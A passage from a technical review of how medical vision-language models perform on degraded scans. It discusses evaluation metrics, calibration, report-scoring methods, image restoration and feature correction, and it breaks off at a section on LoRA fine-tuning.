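A change of habit can also look like damage. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and an artifact makes it readier to report disease, so that sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 50%. Accuracy drops by 7.5 points, but the model can still tell the two groups apart almost as well as before. Signal detection theory measures this ability with

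$$d'=z(\text{sensitivity})+z(\text{specificity}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.8)=0.84$. A model that guesses has a $d'$ of 0. The formula assumes that the model's evidence for disease follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups.

| Case | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
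| Invented model, clean | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 1.68 |
| Invented model, degraded | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 1.64 |
| BiomedCLIP, clean brain MRI | 95.0% | 59% | 77.0% | 1.87 |
| BiomedCLIP, weak noise | 78.2% | 82% | 80.1% | 1.69 |

BiomedCLIP's specificities are reconstructed from its accuracy and sensitivity. If they are right, noise raised its accuracy but slightly lowered its ability to distinguish scans with tumors from healthy ones, though a drop this small could be due to chance.

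For a model that returns probabilities, as BiomedCLIP does, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a better measure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it doesn't depend on where the tester puts the cutoff between "diseased" and "normal". If an artifact lowers accuracy but leaves the AUC unchanged, a new cutoff may restore most of the lost accuracy.

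MedGemma's results on real degraded retinal photographs may reflect such a shift in its answers. In relative terms, its accuracy fell by 41% and its specificity by 77.5%. If its specificity on good photographs was at least 12% higher than its sensitivity, which would fit its pattern on the other tasks, then its sensitivity must have risen, and the model would have become much more likely to call an eye diseased. That would be a serious fault in a screening program, but a different fault from failing to detect disease.

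Some models also resort to guessing the answer from the question. *SURE-VQA*, a framework for testing the robustness of medical VQA models, found that baselines without access to the image can score surprisingly well. A tester can therefore compare each model's answers on degraded images with its answers without an image. If the two sets become more alike as the artifact gets stronger, the model is probably using the image less.

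### Refusals and unreadable answers

Cheng and colleagues sorted the models' responses by hand and counted both refusals and complaints about image quality as wrong answers. They acknowledge that this may underestimate cautious models, since declining to answer can be responsible behavior. MedGemma's drop on retinal photographs could partly come from this rule, because any degraded photograph it flagged as poor would count as an error.

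Automatic scoring adds another source of error. Liu and colleagues told the models to reply with a single letter. If a reply was longer, their program took the first capital letter, and it marked replies with no letter as wrong. Taken literally, this rule would score "Based on the image, the answer is D" as B, and "Cannot be determined" as C. This has little effect if nearly all replies are single letters. But if a model writes longer replies when an image is hard to read, the rule will distort the measured drop in accuracy.

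A scoring failure could also explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's 36.1-point drop to 30.9% in MedFM-Robust, which fits poorly with the other results. If its real accuracy on the degraded images was about 62%, as MedQ-Deg would suggest, and half its replies contained no usable answer, it would score 31%. Cui and colleagues don't mention refusals or unreadable replies, so this is a guess.

Failed requests could also explain Gemini's lower score on degraded images. The clean run needed 500 requests, while 12 generic perturbations at five levels could need 30,000. If the service returned errors or empty replies during the longer run and the program marked them as wrong, only the degraded score would fall. Reading a hundred of Gemini's wrong answers would probably show the cause.

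Any test can avoid this uncertainty by reporting how many answers were right, wrong, declined and unreadable, both for the clean images and for each artifact. If the unreadable count rises under an artifact, the tester should fix the scoring program before interpreting the drop in accuracy.

### How much the prompt matters

Cheng and colleagues used three kinds of prompt. One allowed only a category such as "diseased" or "normal", one let the model answer freely, and one told it to reason step by step. On chest X-rays with weak motion artifacts, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 80.9% with the category-only prompt and 33.1% with the step-by-step prompt. The images were the same, so the change of prompt alone made GPT-4o miss about 48 more of the 100 diseased cases.

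They attribute the decline to refusals, which GPT-4o gave more often when it had to reason step by step. For refusals to explain the whole decline, GPT-4o would have had to refuse to answer on about 59% of the diseased cases and keep its 80.9% sensitivity on the rest. That rate is high but possible for a commercial model with strict rules about medical advice.

A hospital therefore can't apply a published performance drop to its own system if it uses a different prompt. It should test the prompt it plans to use, word for word, on both clean and degraded images. A second prompt is also worth testing to see whether the artifact has a similar effect.

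When a model reasons step by step, its score can also depend on whether the reasoning or the conclusion is graded. MedGemma's reasoning contradicted its conclusion on 43% of the chest X-rays with weak motion. There were only two possible diagnoses, so one of the two was right each time, and scoring the reasoning instead of the conclusion could change MedGemma's accuracy on these images by up to 43 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues saw no such contradictions in the other models. In MedGemma, they became more common as artifacts got stronger, and noise, motion and bias fields caused more of them than cropping and rotation did.

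### Calibration shift

A wrong answer does less harm if the model is visibly unsure of it. To measure confidence, Liu and colleagues asked each question ten times at temperature 1.0 and looked at how well the answers agreed. If $p_i$ is the share of votes for option $i$ out of $K$ options, the confidence is

$$C=1-\frac{H}{\ln K},\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\ln p_i.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the votes, which measures how widely they are spread. Ten identical votes give a confidence of 1, and an even split among all options gives 0. If ten votes over four options split nine to one, $H$ is 0.325 and $\ln 4$ is 1.386, so the confidence is 0.77.

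The calibration shift is the average confidence minus the accuracy, so a positive value means overconfidence. If a model's votes split nine to one on every question, its average confidence would be 0.77. With an accuracy of 60%, its shift would be 0.77 − 0.60 = 0.17.

Liu and colleagues found a positive shift for all 40 models at every level of degradation, and it grew from the clean images to L2. They call this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it. The growth is probably modest. Average accuracy fell by 5.8 points, so if the votes agreed as much as before, the shift would grow by 0.058.

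They also report that weaker models were more overconfident than stronger ones on severely degraded images. This is partly because the formula subtracts accuracy, so if two models' votes agree equally well, the less accurate one always has the larger shift. A plot of confidence against accuracy would show whether the formula explains the whole difference.

### Whether agreement between votes measures confidence

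One way to check the measure is to apply it to a perfectly calibrated model, whose share of votes for an answer always equals the chance that the answer is right. Its calibration shift should be zero. The table shows such a model's scores for its most common answer to four-option questions.

| Votes out of ten | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
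| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 0.77 | 0.90 | −0.13 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.32 | 0.70 | −0.38 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The formula makes a perfectly calibrated model look underconfident in two of the four cases, so zero is not the right reference point. This strengthens Liu and colleagues' finding, because the models had positive shifts even though the scale is biased toward negative values.

The temperature is a bigger problem. If a model assigns four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 at temperature 1.0, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first probability to 0.94. The measured confidence rises from 0.32 to 0.80, although the model has no new information about the image and its preferred answer is the same. Comparing clean and degraded images at a fixed temperature is still fair, but comparing models is less fair because training can make one model's answers more uniform than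 another's at the same temperature.

Answer habits can also raise the confidence score. A model that always chooses option B gets a confidence of 1 even if it can't read the image. If an artifact makes a model default to the option it usually picks, its votes may agree more as the image gets worse.

Agreement between votes therefore measures how repeatable an answer is, which is only loosely related to how sure the model should be. A hospital could still use it by asking a model the same question ten times and sending cases with split votes to a radiologist, but the results from Liu and colleagues suggest that this would catch too few of the additional errors on degraded images.

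The hospital can test such a rule by comparing the accuracy of unanimous answers on clean and degraded images. If unanimous answers are right 90% of the time on clean images but 75% on degraded ones, the rule gives false reassurance. With open models, the tester can skip the voting and read the probability of each option from the model's output.

### Flagging unreadable images

A model could also protect patients by reporting that an image is too poor to read, but the models Cheng and colleagues tested rarely did. On average they flagged 19.4% of brain scans, 12.8% of OCT scans and 11.5% of chest X-rays with strong artifacts. Some models did much better on particular images. MedGemma, for example, flagged 69.0% of OCT scans with a strong bias field and 78.0% of the real retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had marked ungradable. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same rate of 62.9%,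 with the same confidence interval, for both strong motion and strong noise on brain scans, so that figure needs checking. Flagging rates should also be compared with the rate for clean images, since a model that flags everything would score 100%. Quality ratings can also be unreliable. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, pixelation lowered the ratings of 16 open models by an average of 20.6%, but changes in brightness lowered them by only 0.8%, and some models rated corrupted mammograms up to 31% higher than clean ones. Mentioning a world-class institution in the prompt raised the ratings of clean images by 17.2%, and mentioning an old device lowered them by 14.7%. A hospital that wants a model to judge image quality should therefore leave such details out of the prompt.

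## Scoring generated reports and captions

Cui and colleagues also tested captioning. They had five VLMs describe 500 images from ROCOv2, which takes its captions from scientific articles, and scored the descriptions with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. No model's score fell by as much as 0.02, even at high severity, and the relative drops stayed below 7%. MedGemma's score fell the least, by 0.013. Cui and colleagues call captioning highly robust and suggest that it relies on higher-level semantic cues, which low-level corruptions hardly affect.

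This is puzzling, because blur lowered the same models' scores on questions by about 8 points. A model that can't answer a question about a blurred image should also have trouble describing it.

### What a small drop in BLEU can hide

The table gives the scores of two captions against the reference "heart size is normal no pleural effusion". One falsely reports fluid around the lung, and the other is correct but worded differently. BLEU-1 compares single words, and BLEU-4 compares sequences of up to four words.

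| Caption | Words shared | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heart size is normal small pleural effusion" (false) | 6 of its 7 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| "normal cardiac silhouette without effusion" (correct) | 2 of its 5 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The false caption gets the higher score on every metric. If a model wrote the reference word for word for the clean image and the false caption for the degraded one, its BLEU-1 would fall by only 0.14. An average drop of 0.02 could therefore mean a false effusion in one caption out of seven. In 20-word captions, where one wrong word lowers BLEU-1 by 0.05, the same drop could mean a reversed finding in two captions out of five.

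An absolute drop also means little when the clean score is low, as with BLEU in RobustMed-Bench. On the scale used here, Xu and colleagues measured drops below 0.02 under MRI motion, low CT dose and X-ray movement, but these were 12% to 20% of the clean score. The relative drop below 7% is therefore better evidence that the captions were robust, but it still doesn't show whether a finding was reversed or harmlessly reworded.

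A caption can also match many words in the reference caption by naming the type of scan and the body part, which are usually still visible in a poor image. Cui and colleagues also computed CIDEr, which gives less weight to common phrases, but they based their robustness measure on BLEU.

### Models that write much the same report for everyone

A model that wrote "heart size is normal, lungs are clear" for every patient would show no drop in score when artifacts were added to the images. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) used a similar report, a fixed template that lists only normal findings, as a baseline for 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models. On MIMIC-CXR, the template had 2.53 clinically significant errors per report. Only three models did measurably better, and the best had 2.08. On CT, 38 of 41 combinations of model and dataset did worse than the template, mostly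 because the models added findings that the reference report didn't support.

Some of these additions depended little on the image. Reports from the CT model Merlin mentioned a previous hysterectomy in 84% of the studies in one dataset, and in 86% of the studies there whose reference report described a prostate. CT-CHAT's reports mentioned atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) in 57% of the studies where the reference report mentioned it and in 49% of those where it didn't.

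As with questions, a small drop means little until the tester has checked that the output depends on the image.

### Scores that compare clinical content

CheXbert is a program that labels chest X-ray reports. It assigns each of 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart or a pleural effusion, to one of four categories, which *ReEvalMed* (2025) lists as positive, negative, uncertain and blank. The tester labels the generated report and the reference, then compares the two. In the common version that looks only at positive labels, the score is

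$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts observations that are positive in both reports, $FP$ those positive only in the generated report, and $FN$ those positive only in the reference. Some papers use all 14 observations and others only five, so two published CheXbert scores may not be comparable.

If the program labels the two example captions correctly, the false one gets a false positive for effusion and the paraphrase gets none. But CheXbert has no labels for side, size or position, so a report keeps its full score even if it puts a collapsed left lung on the right or calls a large effusion small. The labels also cover only the chest, so CheXbert can't be used to score brain MRI reports.

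RadGraph covers more of the text. It uses a trained network to mark the anatomy and observations in a report, record whether each observation is present or absent, and link related items, such as "effusion" and "pleural". *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) averages the $F_1$ for the marked items and the $F_1$ for the links.

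RadGraph still depends on wording because it compares items literally, as *EditGRPO* (2025) points out. In the example, the reference probably yields five items: heart, size, normal, pleural, and effusion (absent). The false caption yields six items, four of which match, for an item $F_1$ of 0.73. The correct paraphrase yields four, two of which match, for 0.44. So RadGraph can also score the false caption higher. RaTEScore, a related measure, reduces this problem by accepting synonyms.

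GREEN uses a language model with 7 billion parameters, which compares the two reports and counts matched findings and clinically significant errors in six categories. The score is

$$\text{GREEN}=\frac{N_{\text{match}}}{N_{\text{match}}+N_{\text{error}}}.$$

The false caption has one match and one error, so it should score 0.5. The paraphrase has two matches and no errors, so it should score 1. Of the scores described here, only CheXbert and GREEN rank the paraphrase above the false caption.

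GREEN has other weaknesses. Missing one finding lowers the score from 1 to 0.5 if the reference contains one other finding, but only to 0.9 if it contains nine others. A missed collapsed lung also counts the same as any other significant error, a problem that *CRIMSON* (2026) tries to correct by weighting errors by severity. Corbière and colleagues note that when developers used GREEN as a training reward, it favored reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

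Omissions are the bigger concern for an artifact test, since a poor image is likely to hide several findings. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) inserted known errors into reports and found that language models used as judges had particular difficulty counting multiple omissions. A drop in a judge's score could therefore understate how much an artifact worsened the report.

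### How well the scores agree with radiologists

In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) had radiologists judge 970 generated reports, ten for each of 97 chest X-ray studies. The radiologists compared each report with the image itself and accepted it if its clinically relevant findings were correct. They accepted 39%.

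*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from RobustMed-Bench's, compared scores with the number of significant errors radiologists counted in 624 reports. A positive number in the table means that better scores go with better reports.

| Score | Kontogeorgis and colleagues (Spearman) | RadEval (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| RadGraph | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | −0.03 |
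| CheXbert | −0.13 | −0.07 |

Kendall correlations are usually lower than Spearman correlations, but that explains only part of the gap between the columns. GREEN ranks first in both tests and CheXbert ranks last. CheXbert did better in *CRIMSON*, where its correlations with significant-error counts on 50 cases ranged from 0.30 to 0.46.

An artifact test has to compare two reports on the same patient, and neither column quite measures how well a metric does that. Kontogeorgis and colleagues averaged the ten reports for each study before computing the correlations, so the 0.70 shows that GREEN can identify the patients for whom a model writes poor reports. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) explains that comparing across patients is different because reports with more findings offer more chances for error, so a score can look good partly by tracking the number of findings.

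*RadEval* also compared reports within each study, where GREEN's correlation was 0.195. If there are no ties, that means picking the better of two reports about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. BLEU's correlation was 0.153 on a smaller set of studies. Neither score is reliable enough for a hospital to decide whether a particular degraded scan led to a worse report, although averages over many patients can still reveal a large effect.

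RadMatch agrees with radiologists better than earlier scores do. It uses a language model to extract the findings from both reports, match them, and grade each difference. Its correlation with significant errors on the RadEval reports was 0.52, more than twice that of the best earlier score. In a separate audit of 60 studies, radiologists confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. They agreed less often with its judgments of importance. Of 100 errors it had called significant, they judged 75 to be significant.

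Radiologists disagree about which report errors are significant. On a set of body CT reports, two radiologists' error counts had a correlation of 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant errors. A test that counts all changed findings will therefore be more repeatable than one that counts only significant ones.

The reference report can also be wrong. The radiologists working with Kontogeorgis and colleagues judged 30 of the 97 original reports unacceptable by the same criteria. If a model correctly reports a finding that the original omitted, each of these scores can penalize the model.

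Scores are also hard to interpret. MedGemma reached a RadGraph $F_1$ of only 30.3 out of 100 on MIMIC-CXR, but Sellergren and colleagues found that experts expected 81% of its reports to lead to the same clinical decisions as the original reports, or better ones. Readers therefore can't tell from a two-point fall in RadGraph $F_1$ how many patients would be worse off.

Older work often reports only the weaker scores. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) audited 13 studies of medical VLMs. Six used CheXbert or similar labels, four used BLEU or ROUGE, four used human experts, and none used RadGraph, though some of the 13 models don't write reports.

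### A stress test without results

*Stress-Testing of Multimodal Models in Medical Image-Based Report Generation* (Carvalhido, Lopes Cardoso and Cerqueira, 2025) is a two-page plan for a doctoral thesis, published in the AAAI conference proceedings. The planned work seems from its title to be exactly the test that is needed, but the paper names no models to be tested, defines no perturbations and reports no results. Its timeline schedules the stress tests from March 2025 to March 2026, the analysis until September 2026 and the writing until March 2027.

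A follow-up from October 2025, *XAI in Medical Image Report Generation*, is a position paper and also has no results. It proposes using explanation methods, such as maps of the image regions that most influence a report, to choose which perturbations to try. It also notes that datasets used to evaluate report generators seldom contain perturbed images. The AAAI paper is not evidence that report generators are fragile or that they are robust.

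### Report generators on poor chest X-rays

The most relevant results come from Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images*. They had a VLM grade the quality of real chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, based on the exposure deviation index, four automatic quality scores and European quality guidelines. This gave test sets of 1,780 standard, 515 mildly suboptimal and 514 severely suboptimal images. The table shows six models' results as standard / mild / severe. "Tuned" means that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to write reports.

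| Model | CheXbert $F_1$ | RadGraph |
|---|---|---|
| R2GenGPT | 0.275 / 0.291 / 0.275 | 0.279 / 0.255 / 0.269 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.185 / 0.197 / 0.177 | 0.180 / 0.167 / 0.162 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.183 / 0.205 / 0.208 | 0.155 / 0.137 / 0.144 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, tuned | 0.252 / 0.269 / 0.274 | 0.271 / 0.257 / 0.250 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.163 / 0.153 / 0.185 | 0.167 / 0.143 / 0.146 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tuned | 0.243 / 0.239 / 0.275 | 0.266 / 0.243 / 0.248 |

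From standard to severe images, RadGraph scores fell for all six models, a relative drop of 4% to 13%. CheXbert scores fell only for GPT-5.2 and rose for all four Qwen models. Zhu and colleagues describe the degradation of performance as severe. They also say that R2GenGPT declined consistently from standard to mild to severe, but in their table it scored better on the severe images than on the mild ones by five measures, including BLEU-4 and RadGraph.

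The main problem is that the three groups contain different patients. Those with the worst images were sicker, as expected of people X-rayed in bed. In the full collections the test sets were drawn from, 63% of the severe images showed tubes or other devices, compared with 51% of the mild ones, and 35% showed pleural effusions, compared with 29%.

That difference alone can raise CheXbert's $F_1$. A model that detects half of all effusions and wrongly reports an effusion in 10% of patients without one has an $F_1$ of 0.57 if 29% of patients have an effusion, and 0.59 if 35% do. That increase is about as large as many of the differences in the table. RadGraph scores could fall for a similar reason, since sicker patients have more complicated reports. These results therefore can't show whether poor image quality harms reports, or by how much.

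Zhu and colleagues had the material for a better test: 100 pairs of X-rays, checked by radiologists, in which staff had repeated a poor image within 30 minutes. They show one pair where the report improved after the retake, but otherwise used the pairs only to check the quality grader. They counted the grader as correct if it rated the first image equal to or worse than the second, which it did for 99% of pairs. By this measure, a grader that gave every image the same rating would have scored 100%.

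### Other evidence is indirect

*Prior Knowledge Enhances Radiology Report Generation* (2022) added Gaussian noise to the training images of a chest X-ray model. The average of six report scores fell 8%, from 0.308 to 0.282. The model also classified diseases, and its AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.683. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. The report scores fell only slightly despite this large loss of diagnostic information. However, noise in the training images is a different problem from noise in a new patient's scan.

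*MedProbCLIP* (2026) tested models that pick the best existing report for a chest X-ray. It applied blur, noise, rotation, and changes in brightness and contrast at several strengths. Noise did the most harm, even when mild. This suggests that noise can lead a model to the wrong text, though choosing a report is easier than writing one. In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) attacked CT report generators with perturbations designed to mislead them. These perturbations are quite unlike scanner artifacts.

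There is much less evidence on reports than on questions. For questions, four test sets simulate scanner artifacts, and the largest covers 40 models and more than 20,000 degraded image–question pairs. For captions and reports, there is one captioning experiment with 500 images of eight types and one comparison of reports between groups of patients. A short literature search in December 2026 found no test that applied a realistic MRI, CT or X-ray artifact to an image and then counted the findings lost from the model's report.

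### Counting lost, added and changed findings

This test is feasible with current tools. The tester generates two reports from each clean image and two from its degraded version, using the same prompt and settings. A program like RadMatch then splits each report into findings, compares the reports in pairs, and counts the findings that are lost, added or changed, for example from left to right or from present to absent.

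Two reports on the same clean image will also differ, so only differences beyond this normal variation count as an effect of the artifact. The table shows the average differences per report, using invented numbers.

| Reports compared | Lost | Added | Changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and clean again | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Clean and degraded | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Degraded and degraded again | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
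| Clean and another patient's | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 5.0 |

The artifact adds 0.9 differences per report, and 0.7 of them are lost findings. The two degraded reports differ from each other about as much as the two clean ones do, so the model loses findings consistently. If the two degraded reports had differed by 2.0, the artifact would mainly have made the model less predictable.

The last row shows how much the reports depend on the image. If $d$ is the total number of differences, the share of that dependence that the artifact destroys is roughly

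$$\frac{d_{\text{degraded}}-d_{\text{clean}}}{d_{\text{other patient}}-d_{\text{clean}}}=\frac{2.0-1.1}{5.0-1.1}=23\%.$$

If a model writes nearly the same report for every patient, the denominator is close to zero, and the tester should describe the model as unsuitable for the test, not robust. This check should use patients with a similar mix of diseases, since two healthy patients ought to get similar reports.

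At temperature 0, two runs on the same clean image may give identical text, which would make any change look like an effect of the artifact. A harmless alteration, such as shifting the image by one pixel, gives a more useful baseline.

The counts show that a report changed, but a radiologist must judge whether it got worse. The radiologist can check just the findings that differ against the clean image, without knowing which version of the image each report came from. This takes much less time than reading every report in full and avoids relying on a flawed reference report. Statements such as "motion limits assessment of the lung bases" need their own category, as do declined answers to questions.

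The tester also has to decide in advance how to split findings. *RadSEM* (2026) warns that error counts depend on such conventions, since "bilateral effusions" can count as one finding or two.

The choice of images matters more than their number. According to Corbière and colleagues, reports in the chest X-ray collection IU-Xray contain an average of 0.65 significant findings, and the best model recovers 60% of them. A hundred such images would yield only about 39 correct findings that artifacts could remove. A hundred images from MIMIC-CXR, with an average of 2.9 findings each and a recovery rate of 49%, would yield about 142. The analysis should treat the patient as the unit, as with paired answers to questions.

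RadMatch is fast enough for this test. It takes 7 to 13 seconds to compare two chest X-ray reports on two consumer graphics cards, so the four comparisons in the table would take about an hour for 100 patients. Comparing two body CT reports takes 50 seconds, so the same four comparisons would take under six hours.

Researchers could make the same counts on the 100 retake pairs collected by Zhu and colleagues, which have real faults instead of simulated ones. Some differences would arise because the patient took a new breath or was positioned slightly differently, so a radiologist would have to check each changed finding against both images.

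## Making models less sensitive to artifacts

A hospital whose model does badly on degraded scans can restore the scans before the model receives them, correct the features inside the model, or fine-tune the model's weights. Restoration works with any model. Feature correction needs access to the layers of the vision encoder, which the developers of the GPT and Gemini models don't provide.

### Restoring the image first

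A program that denoises a finished scan or removes streaks from it adds no new information about the patient. It combines what is left in the degraded image with patterns learned from other patients' scans. This can still help a VLM, which may fail to use information that is present in the degraded image. But where the artifact has destroyed the evidence, the program fills the gap with typical anatomy, which may differ from the patient's.

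In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration describe a neural network that enlarged a low-resolution CT image but turned one continuous loop of bowel into two and added a structure that looked like plaque. Restoration can also remove real structures. A reader can usually recognize a streak as an artifact, but can detect an invented bowel loop, which looks like anatomy, only by comparing the restored image with the true one.

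SSIM can miss small errors in a restored image. Kc and colleagues instead compare small patches of the restored image and a reference at each spatial frequency. Their program flags a patch if the two stop matching at too low a frequency. Simulated artifacts suit this check because the clean original can serve as the reference.

An image-quality rating may not show whether denoising has removed diagnostic detail. In *Measurement-Aware Multimodal LLM for No-Reference Low-Dose CT Quality Assessment*, Basim, Demiroglu and colleagues (2026) gave a VLM measurements of noise, sharpness and streaks to help it rate CT slices. The measurements led it to give higher ratings to denoised images that were too smooth. A denoiser that erased a faint lesion could therefore receive a better rating.

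Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a full test with medical VLMs in *VisionCAD*. They photographed X-rays on a monitor and restored the photographs with a network trained on pairs of original and photographed images. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote reports on 500 cases from MIMIC-CXR. GPT-4.1's $F_1$ for findings was 35.64 on the originals and 34.19 on the restored photographs, and Gemini's was 41.41 on the originals and 41.29 on the restored photographs.

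These small differences are weak evidence for restoration, because both models also received a list of likely findings from a separate classifier. Without the list, they scored only 26.82 and 34.04 on the originals. Li and colleagues also report no scores for reports written from unrestored photographs, so it is unclear how much restoration helped the VLMs. Restoration clearly helped the classifier, whose AUC was 0.728 on the raw photographs, 0.788 after restoration and 0.799 on the originals. But this gain may not carry over to scanner artifacts, because the restoration network had trained on photographs from the same kind of setup and corrected flaws such as monitor glare.

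*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from restoring degraded ordinary images. Motion blur lowered Qwen-2.5-VL-3B's score on questions about text in photographs from 77.89 to 61.39, and restoration raised it to 70.33. Restoration did not help with out-of-focus blur (54.18 before, 53.86 after), and it lowered some scores on mathematical questions. Those lower scores need to be replicated, because the same table shows Qwen scoring exactly 0 on one set of image questions after every kind of restoration, which looks like a software fault.

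Two newer systems assess image quality before restoring an image. *MedQ-UNI* (2026) trains a VLM to describe the faults in a scan and then restore it, using low-dose CT and undersampled, noisy or motion-affected MRI. In *CLEAR* (2026), a general-purpose model restores an image only if the degradation hides evidence needed for the answer, which should reduce the risk of damaging good images.

A test of restoration needs to score the model on the same questions with clean and degraded images, each with and without restoration. If restoring clean images lowers accuracy, the restoration program is removing details the model uses or adding false ones. When the model writes reports, the tester should also count findings that appear only after restoration.

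### Correcting the features inside the model

Xu and colleagues leave both the image and the model's weights unchanged. Their method, which they tested on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adjusts the features that the vision encoder computes:

1. Collect 100 pairs of clean and degraded images, run them through the encoder and save the features at every layer.
2. At each layer, sort the features for each condition, such as clean MRI or MRI with motion, into eight clusters and save the center of each cluster.
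3. For a new image, find the nearest center at each layer. Each layer casts one vote for the condition that this center represents, and the majority wins. If the winner is "clean", leave the image's features alone.
4. Otherwise, find the nearest cluster for the winning artifact at each layer. For the pairs in that cluster, subtract the degraded features from the clean ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces these differences to a single direction, $p$.
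5. Move the new image's features a small step in that direction.

If $f^l$ stands for the features at layer $l$, the last step is

$$\hat f^{\,l}=f^{\,l}+0.05\,p^{\,l}.$$

The paper doesn't explain how its program handles two problems with PCA, so this step is worth checking when repeating the method. Standard PCA first subtracts the average difference, which removes the shift from degraded to clean that the method needs. The direction it returns can also point the wrong way, from clean to degraded.

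The table shows the drop before and after correction, in points.

| Artifact | SLAKE, closed (accuracy) | SLAKE, open (ROUGE-1) | OmniMedVQA (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI motion | 6.56 → 1.64 | 6.44 → 3.68 | 4.91 → 3.07 |
| MRI aliasing | 22.95 → 16.79 | 27.59 → 14.31 | 24.85 → 20.55 |
| MRI banding | 1.64 → 0.05 | 2.09 → 0.43 | 4.29 → 1.23 |
| CT sparse views | 13.63 → 10.34 | 12.37 → 9.48 | 6.90 → 5.91 |
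| CT low dose | 7.57 → 5.56 | 9.54 → 4.97 | 11.58 → 9.11 |
| X-ray movement | 8.33 → 1.39 | 5.85 → 1.69 | 6.11 → 3.76 |

All 18 accuracy drops shrank with the method, so it probably helps, but how much is less certain. On closed SLAKE questions, it recovered three quarters of the accuracy lost to MRI motion, though that may amount to only three answers. On OmniMedVQA, it recovered 37% of the accuracy lost to motion. For aliasing and both CT artifacts, it recovered between 14% and 27% of the lost accuracy across the two datasets.

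The large gain on open questions about aliased images may have little to do with vision. Correction raised ROUGE-1 from 18.36 to 31.64, but adding a few examples to the prompt without changing the features raised it to 31.12. The examples may only have taught the model the expected style of answer.

Prompting methods also beat feature correction on closed questions for both CT artifacts, with 63.64% against 63.14% for sparse views and 69.70% against 67.92% for low dose. But they are less dependable. The prompt with examples lowered accuracy on X-rays with patient movement from 80.56% to 63.89%.

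The number of clusters matters because the same artifact can shift the features of different images in different directions. Without correction, accuracy on low-dose CT was 65.91%. One cluster lowered it to 61.36%, and two and four clusters also lowered it, while eight raised it to 67.92% and sixteen to 69.70%. Xu and colleagues apparently chose eight after comparing results on the same low-dose questions they report, so the reported low-dose gain is probably too high.

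The method needs example pairs for every artifact it corrects. If a CT scan has metal streaks and the examples cover only low dose and sparse views, the vote must pick one of those or "clean", so the scan gets the wrong correction or none. Xu and colleagues didn't test an artifact missing from the examples or report accuracy on clean images with the method switched on. They also don't say whether the 100 pairs were separate from the test images. If they overlapped, the correction would have used clean versions of the test images.

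Other work gives reason for caution. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that graded chest X-rays) trained a network to move the features of degraded ordinary images toward clean ones, then tested it with four language models on nine benchmarks. With the rest of the system unchanged, the recovered features gave lower scores than the raw ones in 30 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations.

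They then retrained the readout, which converts image features into input for the language model. Retraining usually helped, but it worked better with recovered features than with raw ones in only 10 of 36 cases. The recovery network doesn't seem to have worked well, since on one set of test images it failed to bring the features closer to the clean ones. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the method of Xu and colleagues, but it shows that correcting features can easily do harm.

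Pratama, Ofoghi and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Visual Representation Learning for Medical Visual Question Answering*, had more success with a denoising network between the encoder and the language model. Average accuracy on SLAKE under noise rose from 0.642 to 0.735. But they added Gaussian noise directly to the features in both training and testing. A streak or ghost changes many features together in a way that depends on the image, so this result is little evidence that the network would help with scanner artifacts.

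### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. It keeps each chosen weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two narrow matrices whose product it adds:

$$W'=W+AB.$$

If $W$ is a 768 × 768 matrix and the rank is 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 24,576 entries, about 4% as many as $W$.

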